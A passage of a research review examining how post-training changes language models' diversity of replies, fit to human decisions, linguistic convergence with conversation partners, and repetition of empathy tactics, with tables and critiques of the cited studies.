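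Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity, but on Reddit these models' own replies had a perplexity 22% to 61% higher than the human replies, so the models were more varied than people. The post-trained Mistral model was closer to parity than its base model but still gave human replies a lower probability. This shows that a model can have roughly the right amount of uncertainty and spread it over the wrong replies.

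Part of the rise in perplexity may come from spelling and punctuation. One Reddit user in the data wrote "when i get frustated i change to scout sniper or spy". A model trained to write clean prose will give a low probability to the lowercase "i" and the misspelling, even if it predicts the content well.

MAUVE, another score in the study, compares human and model replies as groups. It takes one human and one model reply from each conversation, sorts their embeddings into clusters, and compares how often each group's replies fall into each cluster. A score of 1 means the groups are indistinguishable, and the score drops if the model misses kinds of reply that people give or often gives kinds that people rarely give. On the open-ended collections, base models above 10 billion parameters scored 0.95 to 0.97, and their post-trained versions scored 0.50 to 0.90. On MultiWOZ there was no consistent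 gap, and Qwen 2.5 14B's score rose from 0.71 to 0.75 after post-training.

MAUVE doesn't account for which conversation each reply belongs to, so shuffling a model's replies among the conversations wouldn't change the model's score. A high score therefore doesn't mean the replies made sense in context. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked whether the chatbot was ChatGPT 4 and, after an evasive answer, wrote "What version are you". The base Mistral model continued with "How can we make you the me?", which is barely a sentence. The post-trained model continued with "What can you do?", which is sensible but generic, and it asked the same question in an LMSYS-Chat example.

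### Dialogue acts and stated preferences

Kang and colleagues also used a classifier to label the dialogue acts in the MultiWOZ replies, such as informing, requesting or thanking. They compared how often single acts, and sequences of two or three, occurred with the human turns and with the model turns. They measured the difference using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

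For sequences of three turns, post-training increased the distance between the model's dialogue acts and people's from 0.346 to 0.407 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.331 to 0.389 for Qwen 3 14B. The increase for Mistral was small, from 0.330 to 0.346. Post-training reduced the distance for Qwen 2.5, from 0.325 to 0.310 for the 7B model and from 0.325 to 0.321 for the 14B model. On single acts, both Qwen 2.5 models and the smaller Qwen 3 model came clearly closer to people. These results don't support a general claim that post-training makes the choice of dialogue acts less human.

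They are also weak evidence about the sequences a model would produce by itself. Kang and colleagues replaced only one turn in each sequence and kept the surrounding acts from the original dialogue, so two of the three acts were always the same as in the human version. The classifier adds some error, since its labels exactly matched the human annotations on 88.6% of human turns. The divergence measures how much a model differs from people, not how varied it is, so a model that used too many different acts would also score badly.

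The difference was clearer in the trip-planning conversations. Both kinds of model were given the traveller's private list of preferences, which might include live music, vegan food or a budget below $90. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which preferences each turn expressed. Post-trained models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 per turn, roughly three to seven times the average of 0.9 for people. Base models averaged 0.9 to 1.2.

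Some of this gap comes from the scoring. Post-trained models tended to reuse the wording of the list, while base models paraphrased it, and Kang and colleagues say this inflated the count for the post-trained models. But the reply to "how are you doing today?" that included outdoor seating and COVID precautions also shows a real difference in timing. A traveller who states half the list in the first turn has less to bring up later. The study did not test whether conversations with these models run out of material sooner, because the models wrote one turn at a time.

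### Models in the user's role

The main objection to using these results as evidence about assistants is that the models were writing the user's turns, which post-training does not prepare them to do. A model may write uniform user turns because it has had little training in writing them, and still vary its own turns as an assistant.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it matters which role a model is trained to play. The researchers fine-tuned base Llama models on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's turns instead of the assistant's. On a measure of how few words opening messages share, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 94.6%, about the same as real users (94.0%). GPT-4o, prompted to play a user, scored 74.4%. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to make a model's messages less varied, at least when the training data is as varied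 as real users' messages. Models fine-tuned from a base checkpoint also predicted human turns better than those fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned one, so some of the effect of assistant training persisted.

Their results also complicate the comparison of base and post-trained models. Before any training on user turns, the base Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48.1 on WildChat users' messages, even when given a summary of what the user wanted, and the instruction-tuned version had 21.4. Kang and colleagues found the reverse for Llama 3.1 8B, also on WildChat, where perplexity was 4.3 for the base model and 5.3 after post-training. The studies used different prompts, and only Naous and colleagues included opening messages. It's unclear which difference matters most, but a base model's fit to human text evidently depends heavily on how researchers prompt it.

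For assistants in their own role, the evidence for a loss of diversity comes mainly from single prompts, such as those of Karouzos and colleagues. It points in the same direction. The figures from Kang and colleagues are best read as a measure of how much of the base model's range a researcher can still reach by asking a post-trained model to be somebody else. (Letting the base model write candidates and a post-trained model choose among them recovered much of that range.)

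### Fit to human decisions

Psychological experiments provide a test that depends less on conversational roles. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of experiments in which 208,021 participants gave about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. The researchers gave models the transcript up to each response and measured the probability the models assigned to the participant's actual response.

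The tests covered the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. In almost every direct comparison, the base model gave human responses a higher probability than its post-trained version did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. The effect grew across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. The greater loss of diversity in Qwen 3 than in Qwen 2.5 on Reddit fits this trend, although the Qwen 3 models there were also the only reasoning models.

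Post-trained models also did worse when Binz and colleagues checked how often each model's first choice matched the participant's, so post-training had changed which answers came first as well as how much probability they got. Making models more decisive would not have this effect by itself. If a base model gives 60% to the answer that most people choose and post-training raises this to 95%, the likelihood of the minority's answers falls sharply, but the model's first choice stays the same.

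Further training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from human experiments, predicted people better on tasks outside its training set, with an average effect of 0.28. Describing the participant's age, nationality and other characteristics in the prompt made almost no difference to any model.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 matched pairs on 10,050 human decisions that depend on a history with another player. The decisions come from four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players alternate offers for dividing a sum of money. In persuasion, a seller who may be lying recommends a product to a buyer over 20 rounds. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The fourth kind is simple games of cooperation or coordination over ten rounds.

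For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the dialogue so far, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The model in each pair whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won the comparison. The researchers dropped a pair from a game if either model gave too little probability to valid choices, or if both predicted poorly. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons.

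When people played only once, the result reversed.

| Human decisions | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Simple games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Simple games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same change happened within the longer games. Post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. The base models' advantage remained at about five to one whether both models got plain text or both got the chat template, so prompt format doesn't explain it.

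Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a difference between how people ought to act and how they do act. In the one-round games, people's choices were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and post-trained models' predictions were closer to it than base models' were. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and return favours. Annotators may not reward such behaviour in an assistant, but base models' training data contains plenty of it. The reversal also makes it unlikely that post-training just damaged what the models had learned about people, since that damage would have shown in the one-round games too.

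The lottery results seem to conflict with those of Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training reduced the fit in every domain, including risky choices. The difference in measures may explain part of this. An overconfident model scores much worse on likelihood, but its correlation can stay high if it merely exaggerates every preference. Also, many of the experiments Binz and colleagues used are long series of trials, with all the participant's earlier responses in the prompt, so they resemble the repeated games more than the single choices.

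The multi-round result is more relevant to long conversations, because what a person says at turn 20 depends on the first 19 turns. Post-trained models were worse at predicting decisions that depend on such a history. But predicting someone else's next move is a different task from writing varied replies, and neither study measured how varied the models' own choices were.

### Lost variety and noise

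On a more favourable reading, much of the variety that post-training removes is not worth keeping in an assistant. A base model's variety includes errors, abandoned sentences and lines such as "How can we make you the me?"

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, make a detailed case along these lines. They compared three matched pairs on maths, coding, sentence completion and stories, with 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. Their measure, canopy entropy, is the total uncertainty about an answer, including its length:

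CE* = H(N, Y_1 … Y_N | X)

Here X is the prompt, N is the length of the answer and the Ys are its tokens. Uncertainty per token fell after fine-tuning for every model and task. Total uncertainty can still rise if answers get longer, just as a tree with fewer branches at each fork can have more leaves if it is taller.

For stories, canopy entropy rose by 29% after post-training in Gemma 3 12B when the researchers computed uncertainty from only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. When they used 5,000 tokens, the increase shrank to 4%, with a standard error of 7 points. When they put five example answers in the prompt, canopy entropy fell after post-training for all three models on all four tasks. Without examples, the base models had often written one short line and stopped, which kept their canopy entropy low.

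Their other findings held up better. In base models, longer answers tended to have less uncertainty per token, which suggests that the extra text was repetitive. Fine-tuning made the relationship between length and uncertainty per token more positive in 11 of 12 cases, and in 9 of 12 when the prompt included examples. A post-trained model's longer answers are therefore not necessarily padding.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much variety of meaning increases with uncertainty about tokens. A model that gives equal probability to "began" and "started" is uncertain about the word, but the story is the same either way. In a regression that controlled for task, prompt, length and model family, the slope between uncertainty per token and variety of meaning rose from 0.69 in base models to 2.01 in fine-tuned ones, so the same increase in uncertainty went with a much larger increase in variety.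 This doesn't mean that fine-tuned models gave more varied answers overall, because they had much less uncertainty, and at the same uncertainty and length the regression gave them a lower baseline of variety.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a similar conclusion by counting only usable answers. For programs, they divided the number of different working programs by the number of attempts. If a base model writes ten programs and two work, each doing something different, it scores 0.2. A post-trained model with eight working programs out of ten, but only four different ones, scores 0.4. By this kind of measure, preference-trained models were more diverse than base models on both programs and stories. For programs, the gain came from having more that worked, and the working programs were less varied when compared only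 with one another.

The likelihood results can help test whether noise is the whole explanation. Suppose a base model gives 80% of its probability to replies that a person might write and 20% to nonsense. If post-training only removed the nonsense, the probability of every human reply would be multiplied by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the perplexity of human replies would fall. In Kang and colleagues' data, perplexity rose in all 30 comparisons. Post-training must therefore have moved probability away from replies that people give, unless the whole rise comes from factors such as spelling or the different prompts. The accuracy check by Binz and colleagues makes such an explanation less likely, since it concerns people's choices and involves no spelling.

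Some of the lost variety was still noise. The base models' replies on Reddit were more surprising than the human ones, as one would expect if the models wrote things that people wouldn't. The evidence fits a loss of both noise and human-like replies. Losing the noise is clearly good for an assistant. The loss of human-like replies matters more for a model that imitates users, though it could also leave an assistant with fewer good ways to respond.

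### From one turn to the next

The diversity of possible next turns doesn't alone show how much a model's turns vary over a conversation. Kang and colleagues used fixed transcripts, so no model wrote two turns in a row. A model with a low Vendi score at every point could still write successive turns that differ a lot from each other.

*Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that alignment reduced variety across different inputs less than variety among answers to the same input. This gives some reason to expect a smaller loss of variety between turns, since each new turn in a conversation is a different input. But unlike a separate prompt, each turn also contains all the model's earlier replies, and a model that tends to continue in the style of its previous turns could become repetitive for that reason alone.

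## How closely models adapt to the other speaker

People in conversation tend to adopt some of their partner's wording, grammar and style, which linguists call convergence, accommodation or alignment. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a well-known demonstration by Garrod and Anderson (1987), in which pairs of people playing a maze game settled on a shared scheme for describing positions in it.

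Convergence can make a conversation flatter or more varied. If a user moves from short, joking messages to a long and serious one, a model that adapts to the user will vary its own turns too. But a model that mostly repeats the user's words and sentence patterns adds little to the conversation. Post-trained models usually reuse less of the previous turn's vocabulary than base models do, but they repeat more names. Whether post-training changes how much grammar they reuse, and in which direction, depends on whether the comparison adjusts for reply length.

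### The substitution method

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared matched pairs by having each model take over one side of a conversation between two people. The first five turns stayed as they were. The model then wrote all of the second speaker's remaining turns (6, 8, 10 and so on), with its own earlier replies in the prompt. The first speaker's turns stayed the same throughout.

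Every model reply can therefore be compared with what the person said at that point. The researchers measured how closely each of the two replies resembled the turn just before it. They also compared that earlier turn with one picked at random from another conversation in the same collection, to show how much two turns match by chance.

The researchers tested eight pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and gave both versions the same instruction to continue the conversation. They used 707 short dialogues from DailyDialog, which draws on websites for people learning English, along with 1,000 from film scripts and 1,000 from interviews on NPR, an American radio network.

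The method has some of the weaknesses of fixed transcripts. If a model orders breakfast for eight o'clock where the person said half past seven, the next human turn still responds to half past seven. The researchers also capped replies at 40 tokens, although turns in the radio interviews averaged about 48 words. The conversations are scripted or formal, so they may not show how much people converge in ordinary talk. In the film scripts, human replies matched the previous turn's length only barely better than random turns did.

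### Length, wording and names

Blevins and colleagues measured four features. The first is length. For two successive turns of lengths a and b, the score is

1 − |a − b|/(a + b)

If one speaker's turn has 10 words and the reply has 30, the difference is 20 and the sum is 40, so the score is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. A 10-word reply to a 30-word turn also scores 0.5, so the score doesn't show which speaker wrote more. Two turns of equal length score 1.

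The second feature is the use of function words, the small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions. The researchers applied the same formula to how often the two turns used each of nine classes of these words, and averaged the results. The third is how often a reply repeats a proper noun from the previous turn. The fourth is token novelty, the share of a reply's distinct words that are not in the previous turn. The formula printed for novelty is

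|w_t ∩ w_(t−1)| / |w_t|

Here w_t is the set of words in the reply and w_(t−1) is the set in the turn before it. This formula gives overlap, the opposite of novelty. If the question is "When does the museum open?" and the reply is "The museum opens at nine," two of the reply's five words, "the" and "museum", are in the question, so the formula gives 0.4, while the novelty is 0.6. The published scores must be novelty, because random turns score higher than real replies.

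The table shows the scores on DailyDialog before and after post-training. Higher scores mean more convergence in the first three columns and less in the last.

| DailyDialog | Length | Function words | Names | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.015 | 0.76 |
| Random turns | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1B | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.019 → 0.051 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3B | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.022 → 0.045 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
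| Llama 8B | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.020 → 0.037 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Llama 70B | – | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.017 → 0.039 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 1B | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.022 → 0.053 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.018 → 0.057 | 0.67 → 0.76 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.68 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.014 → 0.052 | 0.67 → 0.76 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.020 → 0.067 | 0.69 → 0.76 |

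Some of the published length scores look like copying errors. Those for Llama 70B are identical before and after post-training, so the table leaves them out. The length scores for the radio interviews are unusable because, for all 16 models, they match the film script scores to the last digit. All these suspect scores are part of the paper's count of how often models matched length more closely than people did.

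The clearest results are for novelty and names, which both rose after post-training in all eight pairs on all three collections. Matching of function words fell in all eight pairs on DailyDialog and the film scripts, and hardly changed on the radio interviews. Matching of length fell in all seven usable pairs on the film scripts, but on DailyDialog it clearly fell only for the two largest Gemma models and rose for three smaller models.

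Base models reused more of the previous turn's wording than people did. On DailyDialog, 76% of the words in a human reply were new, compared with 66–69% for base models. Post-training brought every model closer to the human figure, and three of the Gemma models reached it. On the radio interviews, most post-trained models reused less than people did.

On DailyDialog, by contrast, post-training made models repeat names more often. People and base models rarely repeated them, while post-trained models did so about 2.5 to 4.6 times as often as people. In the radio interviews, however, people repeated names far more (0.26) than base models did (0.11 to 0.14), so the increase after post-training brought the models closer to people.

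Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models converge because they learn to continue documents in a consistent style, often that of a single author. They also suggest that post-training encourages models to introduce new information. They did not test either idea. Longer replies may also raise measured novelty. The measure counts each distinct word once, so common words such as "the" and "you", which the previous turn probably also contains, make up a smaller share of the words counted in a long reply.

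Some of the base models' apparent convergence on function words isn't adaptation. In one dialogue, a customer said "I will take ten." The person replied, "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?", while the base version of Llama 70B replied, "Do you want them delivered?" Neither the customer's turn nor the model's reply contains a quantifier such as "some", so the model matched the customer on quantifiers better than the person did. Only about a quarter of turns contain a quantifier, so a model that seldom uses them will match most turns without adapting.

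The models also picked up the style of the person they replaced. People's turns tend to resemble their own earlier turns more than their partner's, and on most measures the models' first replies likewise resembled the replaced person's turns more than the partner's. In an ordinary chat, a model has no human turns on its own side to imitate, so the substitution method, like other tests on human transcripts, may make models look more varied than they are in normal use.

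### Reuse of grammar

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) analysed the grammar of the same DailyDialog replies, using a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, to split each turn into grammatical rules. The sentence "The reader reviewed the paper" uses three rules: a sentence can be a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, a noun phrase can be a determiner followed by a noun, and a verb phrase can be a past-tense verb followed by a noun phrase. For each rule in a person's turn, Eberstadt checked whether the reply used it too, at 1,901 points per model.

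By this count, post-training increased convergence. Base models reused 14–17% of the rules in the previous turn and post-trained models reused 19–26%, with an increase in all eight pairs. Pooling the pairs gives an odds ratio of 1.56. (The odds are the probability that a reply reuses a rule divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the odds ratio divides the odds after post-training by the odds before.)

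But post-trained models also shared more grammar with turns they had never seen. When Eberstadt paired each reply with a human turn from a different conversation, the odds that the reply contained a given rule from that turn were about twice as high for post-trained models as for base models. This general overlap also raises a reply's overlap with the turn before it, so the effect of the conversation itself is the gain from replacing the unrelated turn with the real one. That replacement multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for base models and 2.4 for post-trained models, a ratio of 0.73.

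This happens because post-trained models' replies contain more grammatical structure. Suppose one speaker's turn uses 10 grammatical rules. A short reply uses 5 rules, 3 of them from that turn, and a long reply uses 20 rules, 5 of them from that turn. The long reply repeats more of the turn's rules, but they make up only a quarter of the rules it uses, compared with three-fifths for the short reply. When Eberstadt held the number of different rules in the reply constant, the odds ratio dropped from 1.56 to 0.60, so post-trained models reused less grammar than base models in replies with the same number of different rules.

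Holding size constant also has a drawback, because the two kinds of model often write replies of different sizes. Eberstadt repeated the analysis using only the range of sizes that both kinds produced and got a similar odds ratio, 0.66, but this kept only a third of the replies from the largest post-trained Gemma model. The 1.56 figure is closer to what a user would notice, since it describes the replies as the models wrote them, while 0.60 better measures how strongly a model tends to copy.

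The comparison with people also depends on whether size is held constant. Without that correction, base models reused grammar about as much as people did, and every post-trained model reused more. With it, the odds of reuse were 2 to 2.5 times the human level for base models and 1.2 to 1.7 times for five of the post-trained models. The other three post-trained models, all from the Gemma family, did not differ detectably from people.

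These results are compatible with those of Blevins and colleagues. Post-trained models put more material into a reply, so it shares more grammar with the previous turn, although a larger proportion of its words and constructions is new. They also stay closer to the subject. Eberstadt found that all 16 models' replies were closer in meaning to the previous turn than human replies were, and that post-training brought them closer still in all eight pairs. The increase in names fits this pattern, since repeating a name is one way to stay on the subject.

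A second measure of shared wording, which gives more weight to rare words, rose in four pairs and fell in four. Names are often rare words, which may be why this measure doesn't show the consistent fall in shared wording that the novelty scores do. Neither this measure nor the one for meaning includes a comparison with unrelated turns, so they can't separate adapting to the other speaker from answering the question.

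### Why less mirroring can be more human-like

People don't always mirror each other. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) studied two collections of recorded everyday conversation in Britain, with 6,616 and 95,169 turns. They compared each turn's grammar with that of the other speaker's preceding turns, then repeated the comparison with random turns in place of the other speaker's.

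People who repeat words tend to repeat the grammar around them, so the researchers controlled for shared words. After this correction, people shared slightly less grammar with the turn just before theirs than chance would predict. In one example, a speaker mentioned that it was Eileen's anniversary and the other replied "Oh bugger Eileen!", repeating the name in a new construction.

How much speakers adapt to each other depends on the task. Healey and colleagues cite earlier work that found people repeated grammar more than chance would predict when describing a route to each other, but less than chance in phone calls on set topics. Partners finding their way through a maze benefit from a shared way of describing it, while friends who are chatting have less need for one.

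A base model that is twice as likely, in odds terms, as a person to reuse the other speaker's grammar in a reply of the same size is therefore adapting too much. When post-training lowers those odds, the model becomes more like a person, so the drop in mirroring isn't evidence of flattening. The same applies to the rise in new words on DailyDialog and the film scripts.

Length is a counterexample. On DailyDialog, the post-trained versions of Gemma 12B and 27B matched the length of the previous turn less well (0.65 and 0.61) than random human turns did (0.66). Random turns have the usual range of human lengths, so a lower score suggests that these models' replies differed from human turns in some regular way, probably by being longer. A model that always wrote 35 words to a person whose turns had 13 would score 0.54. It would converge less than people do, and its replies would all be the same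 length. The spread of reply lengths would show whether something like this happened, but the published scores don't include it.

Assistants in real use still converge more than people do on some features. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed conversations in eight languages between ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and its users. For a feature such as a particular word, the score is

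P(reply has it | previous turn has it) − P(reply has it)

If "recipe" appears in 5% of a model's replies overall and in 45% of its replies to messages that contain the word, the score is the difference, 0.40. On frequent nouns in English, ChatGPT scored 0.44 and its users 0.14, while pairs of people in two other collections scored 0.10 to 0.13. On function words, ChatGPT scored 0.068, about twice its users' 0.035.

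ChatGPT's replies may score higher on nouns partly because long replies can include more of the user's words. The study compares models with people and doesn't include a base model, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that post-training reduces some kinds of mirroring. A post-trained model can converge less than its base version and still converge more than a person.

### Adaptation over whole conversations

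The substitution studies measure how closely a reply follows the turn before it. Other studies compare early turns with late ones to see whether speakers become more alike during a conversation.

*LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B Instruct adapt their grammar to the other speaker. The researchers made 17 versions of each model by giving it different instructions about how to talk. Each version then talked with every other version of the same model about what makes a day good. For each grammatical rule used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half. They made the same check against a speaker from an unrelated conversation.

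Being in the same conversation multiplied the odds of a match by about 1.22 for GPT-4o and by 1.26 for people in Switchboard, a collection of American phone calls between strangers. For Llama, the paper's table and text give different coefficients, which correspond to factors of 1.66 and 1.44. In another set of about 500 conversations per model, the two speakers' grammar became gradually more similar throughout, with the biggest change at the start.

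GPT-4o therefore adapted about as much as people did by this measure. The study didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether post-training strengthened or weakened the tendency. Both speakers were also models, and two models can converge in style in ways that a person might resist. Kandra and colleagues excluded conversations that ended in repeating patterns, including 12 of GPT-4o's 136, so the results leave out the most obviously flat conversations.

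Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, found a much larger difference between models and people. They had models write both sides of phone calls modelled on Switchboard and measured the similarity of successive turns over the first ten pairs of turns on the main topic. With the researchers' basic prompt, GPT-4's score for shared grammar rose from 0.28 in the first five pairs to 0.33 in the next five, while the human score fell from 0.16 to 0.14.

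Length probably inflates the difference, since turns by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 53 to 84 words and human turns averaged 14. The same model also wrote both speakers' lines, so they would sound alike even without adaptation, although that wouldn't explain why the similarity rose. Two other post-trained models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, wrote much shorter turns and stayed close to the human scores, so post-training doesn't always exaggerate alignment. But these two models also wrote each call in one go, which may explain why their scores were closer to the human ones.

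In chats with real users, GPT-4o seems to do most of its adapting at once. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) compared its use of function words with that of its own user and of random users in 1,319 conversations. Its first reply was more similar to its own user than to random users by 0.171. The next ten were more similar by an average of 0.068, with no trend across them. Users adapted more slowly, and their use of words like "I" and "you" gradually became more like the model's. Blevins also found no consistent change during ChatGPT conversations. These studies suggest that the mirroring of users changes little after the opening.

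Speakers can also converge in how complex their sentences are, without sharing any particular construction. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five collections of human conversation and in chats between people and models in English and German. Its four measures include how many levels a sentence's structure has and how far apart its grammatically linked words are.

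The researchers divided each conversation into eight phases. A conversation counted as converging if the gap between the speakers was smaller in the last phase than in the first and had narrowed at least twice along the way. The researchers also shuffled the turns many times and applied the test again, because some conversations will pass by luck.

Convergence was strongest in a German collection of conversations in which one person explains a board game to another. On a measure that combines sentence length and depth, 76% of these conversations converged, compared with 48% after shuffling. For English chats with models, 41% converged, compared with 47% after shuffling. People and models did not converge on any of the four measures in either language.

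The evidence that people converge is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Wang and colleagues count four of the five human collections as converging, but one of the four passes only at a loose threshold (p < 0.1) and another passes on just one measure. In a second analysis, they compared the overall pattern of the four measures instead of each one separately and found nearly the opposite, with steady convergence in the chats with models and in only one of the human collections. This might happen if one speaker's longer sentences went with the other's deeper ones, but that pattern is harder to interpret than a narrowing gap.

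The study compares early turns with late ones, and human conversations with chats that involve a model. It includes no base models and treats all the assistants as one group. Asking a chatbot for help is also a different task from explaining a game, which may account for the lack of convergence.

As people adapt to each other, their turns can also get shorter, because they no longer need to spell out what they both know. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe the same ten abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds. Human pairs cut their average description from 20 words to 6, often by settling on a short name for a figure. Pairs of GPT-5 models went from 58 words to 56. But by the end they repeated about twice as much of their earlier wording as people did, and they almost always picked the right figure.

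In mixed pairs, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt. With its default prompt, GPT-5 used consistent wording, which helped its partner, but its descriptions were nearly as long in the last rounds as in the first. The models in *DigitalCoach* also did not shorten their turns, unlike human coaches. A prompt that asked for brief, human-like descriptions solved the length problem, and training can also teach models to shorten repeated references. But pairs using that prompt still shared less wording and made more mistakes than human pairs.

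## Repeated moves, questions and initiative

Two turns can share almost no words and still do the same thing. A friend who recommends a long walk in one message and an early night in the next has given advice twice. Researchers measure this kind of repetition by labelling what each turn does and counting how often the same label recurs. Assistants repeat their moves more than people do, but much of the difference may come from the length of their turns. The evidence on questions, which includes a base model, shows a modest drop in questions during preference optimisation, on top of a larger gap that existed before any post-training.

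### Empathy tactics

Zhan and colleagues studied conversations in which one person seeks emotional support. They looked for ten "empathy tactics": advice, information, offers of help, questions, paraphrasing, validation, expressing emotion, encouragement, self-disclosure and reappraisal (helping someone see a situation differently, as in "That was out of your control"). For each tactic, they fine-tuned a separate classifier, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to detect that tactic in individual sentences.

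The classifiers had an average F1 of 0.80 on held-out sentences. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The classifiers did best on questions (0.94) and advice (0.87) and worst on reappraisal (0.59). People wrote all the test sentences, so these scores don't show how accurate the classifiers are on text written by models.

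The researchers applied the classifiers to 322 conversations between users and three assistants, and to 50 conversations between people. They then computed the "stickiness" of each tactic T, which is the probability that it reappears in the supporter's next turn:

stickiness(T) = P(T in turn t | T in turn t − 1)

If a supporter gives advice in ten turns and gives it again in the next turn six times, the stickiness of advice is 0.6. The table shows the average stickiness across tactics and two ordinary measures of similarity between successive turns. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other.

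| Supporter | Pairs of turns | Shared word pairs | BERTScore | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that standard similarity metrics miss the repetition. BERTScore did miss it, and was slightly higher for people than for the models. But counting the word pairs shared between turns picks up part of the difference, since the models shared four to five times as many as people did.

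The three models date from 2022 and 2023, and about three-quarters of the model data comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the study provides little evidence about current assistants. It also provides little evidence about the effect of post-training because it has no base model for comparison.

### How much repetition chance would produce

Stickiness depends heavily on how common a tactic is. Suppose a supporter rolls a ten-sided die before each turn and gives advice unless it shows a 9 or a 10. The turns are independent of each other, but advice follows advice 80% of the time, so its stickiness is 0.8. The models that Zhan and colleagues studied gave advice in 64–89% of their turns and information in 63–80%, so both tactics would have had high stickiness even if the models had chosen them at random at those rates. Zhan and colleagues also observe that the tactics models overuse are the ones they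 repeat most, but independent turns would produce the same pattern.

Longer turns raise the prevalence of every tactic. The paper doesn't give turn lengths for the three assistants, but it does for a later test of two small Qwen 3 models. In the table below, average prevalence is the number of different tactics per turn divided by ten, which is roughly the stickiness that would result if turns were independent. The last two rows show the models after reinforcement learning that rewarded the quality of their counselling.

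| Supporter | Words per turn | Tactics per turn | Average prevalence | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 70 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, quality reward | 199 | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3 4B, quality reward | 205 | 6.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Stickiness exceeds prevalence by 0.07 for people and by 0.06 for the smaller Qwen model, so prevalence accounts for almost all of the difference in stickiness between the two. The larger model's excess is about 0.10, slightly more than people's. Training for quality raised the stickiness of both models, but it also made their turns nearly three times as long and increased the number of tactics in each turn. The excess fell to about 0.01. If the published averages give more weight to common tactics, chance would explain even more of the stickiness.

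These figures come from a static test in which the Qwen models continued transcripts written by human supporters, so they may not apply to GPT-4 and the other two assistants.

Zhan and colleagues partly address the problem of prevalence with a second probability:

P(T in turn t | T not in turn t − 1)

If turns are independent, this equals the stickiness, however common the tactic is. For the supporter with the die, both are 0.8. In the published results, the two probabilities are close for people and far apart for the models. Whether the models used a tactic in one turn therefore helped predict whether they would use it in the next, which is good evidence that prevalence alone doesn't explain their stickiness.

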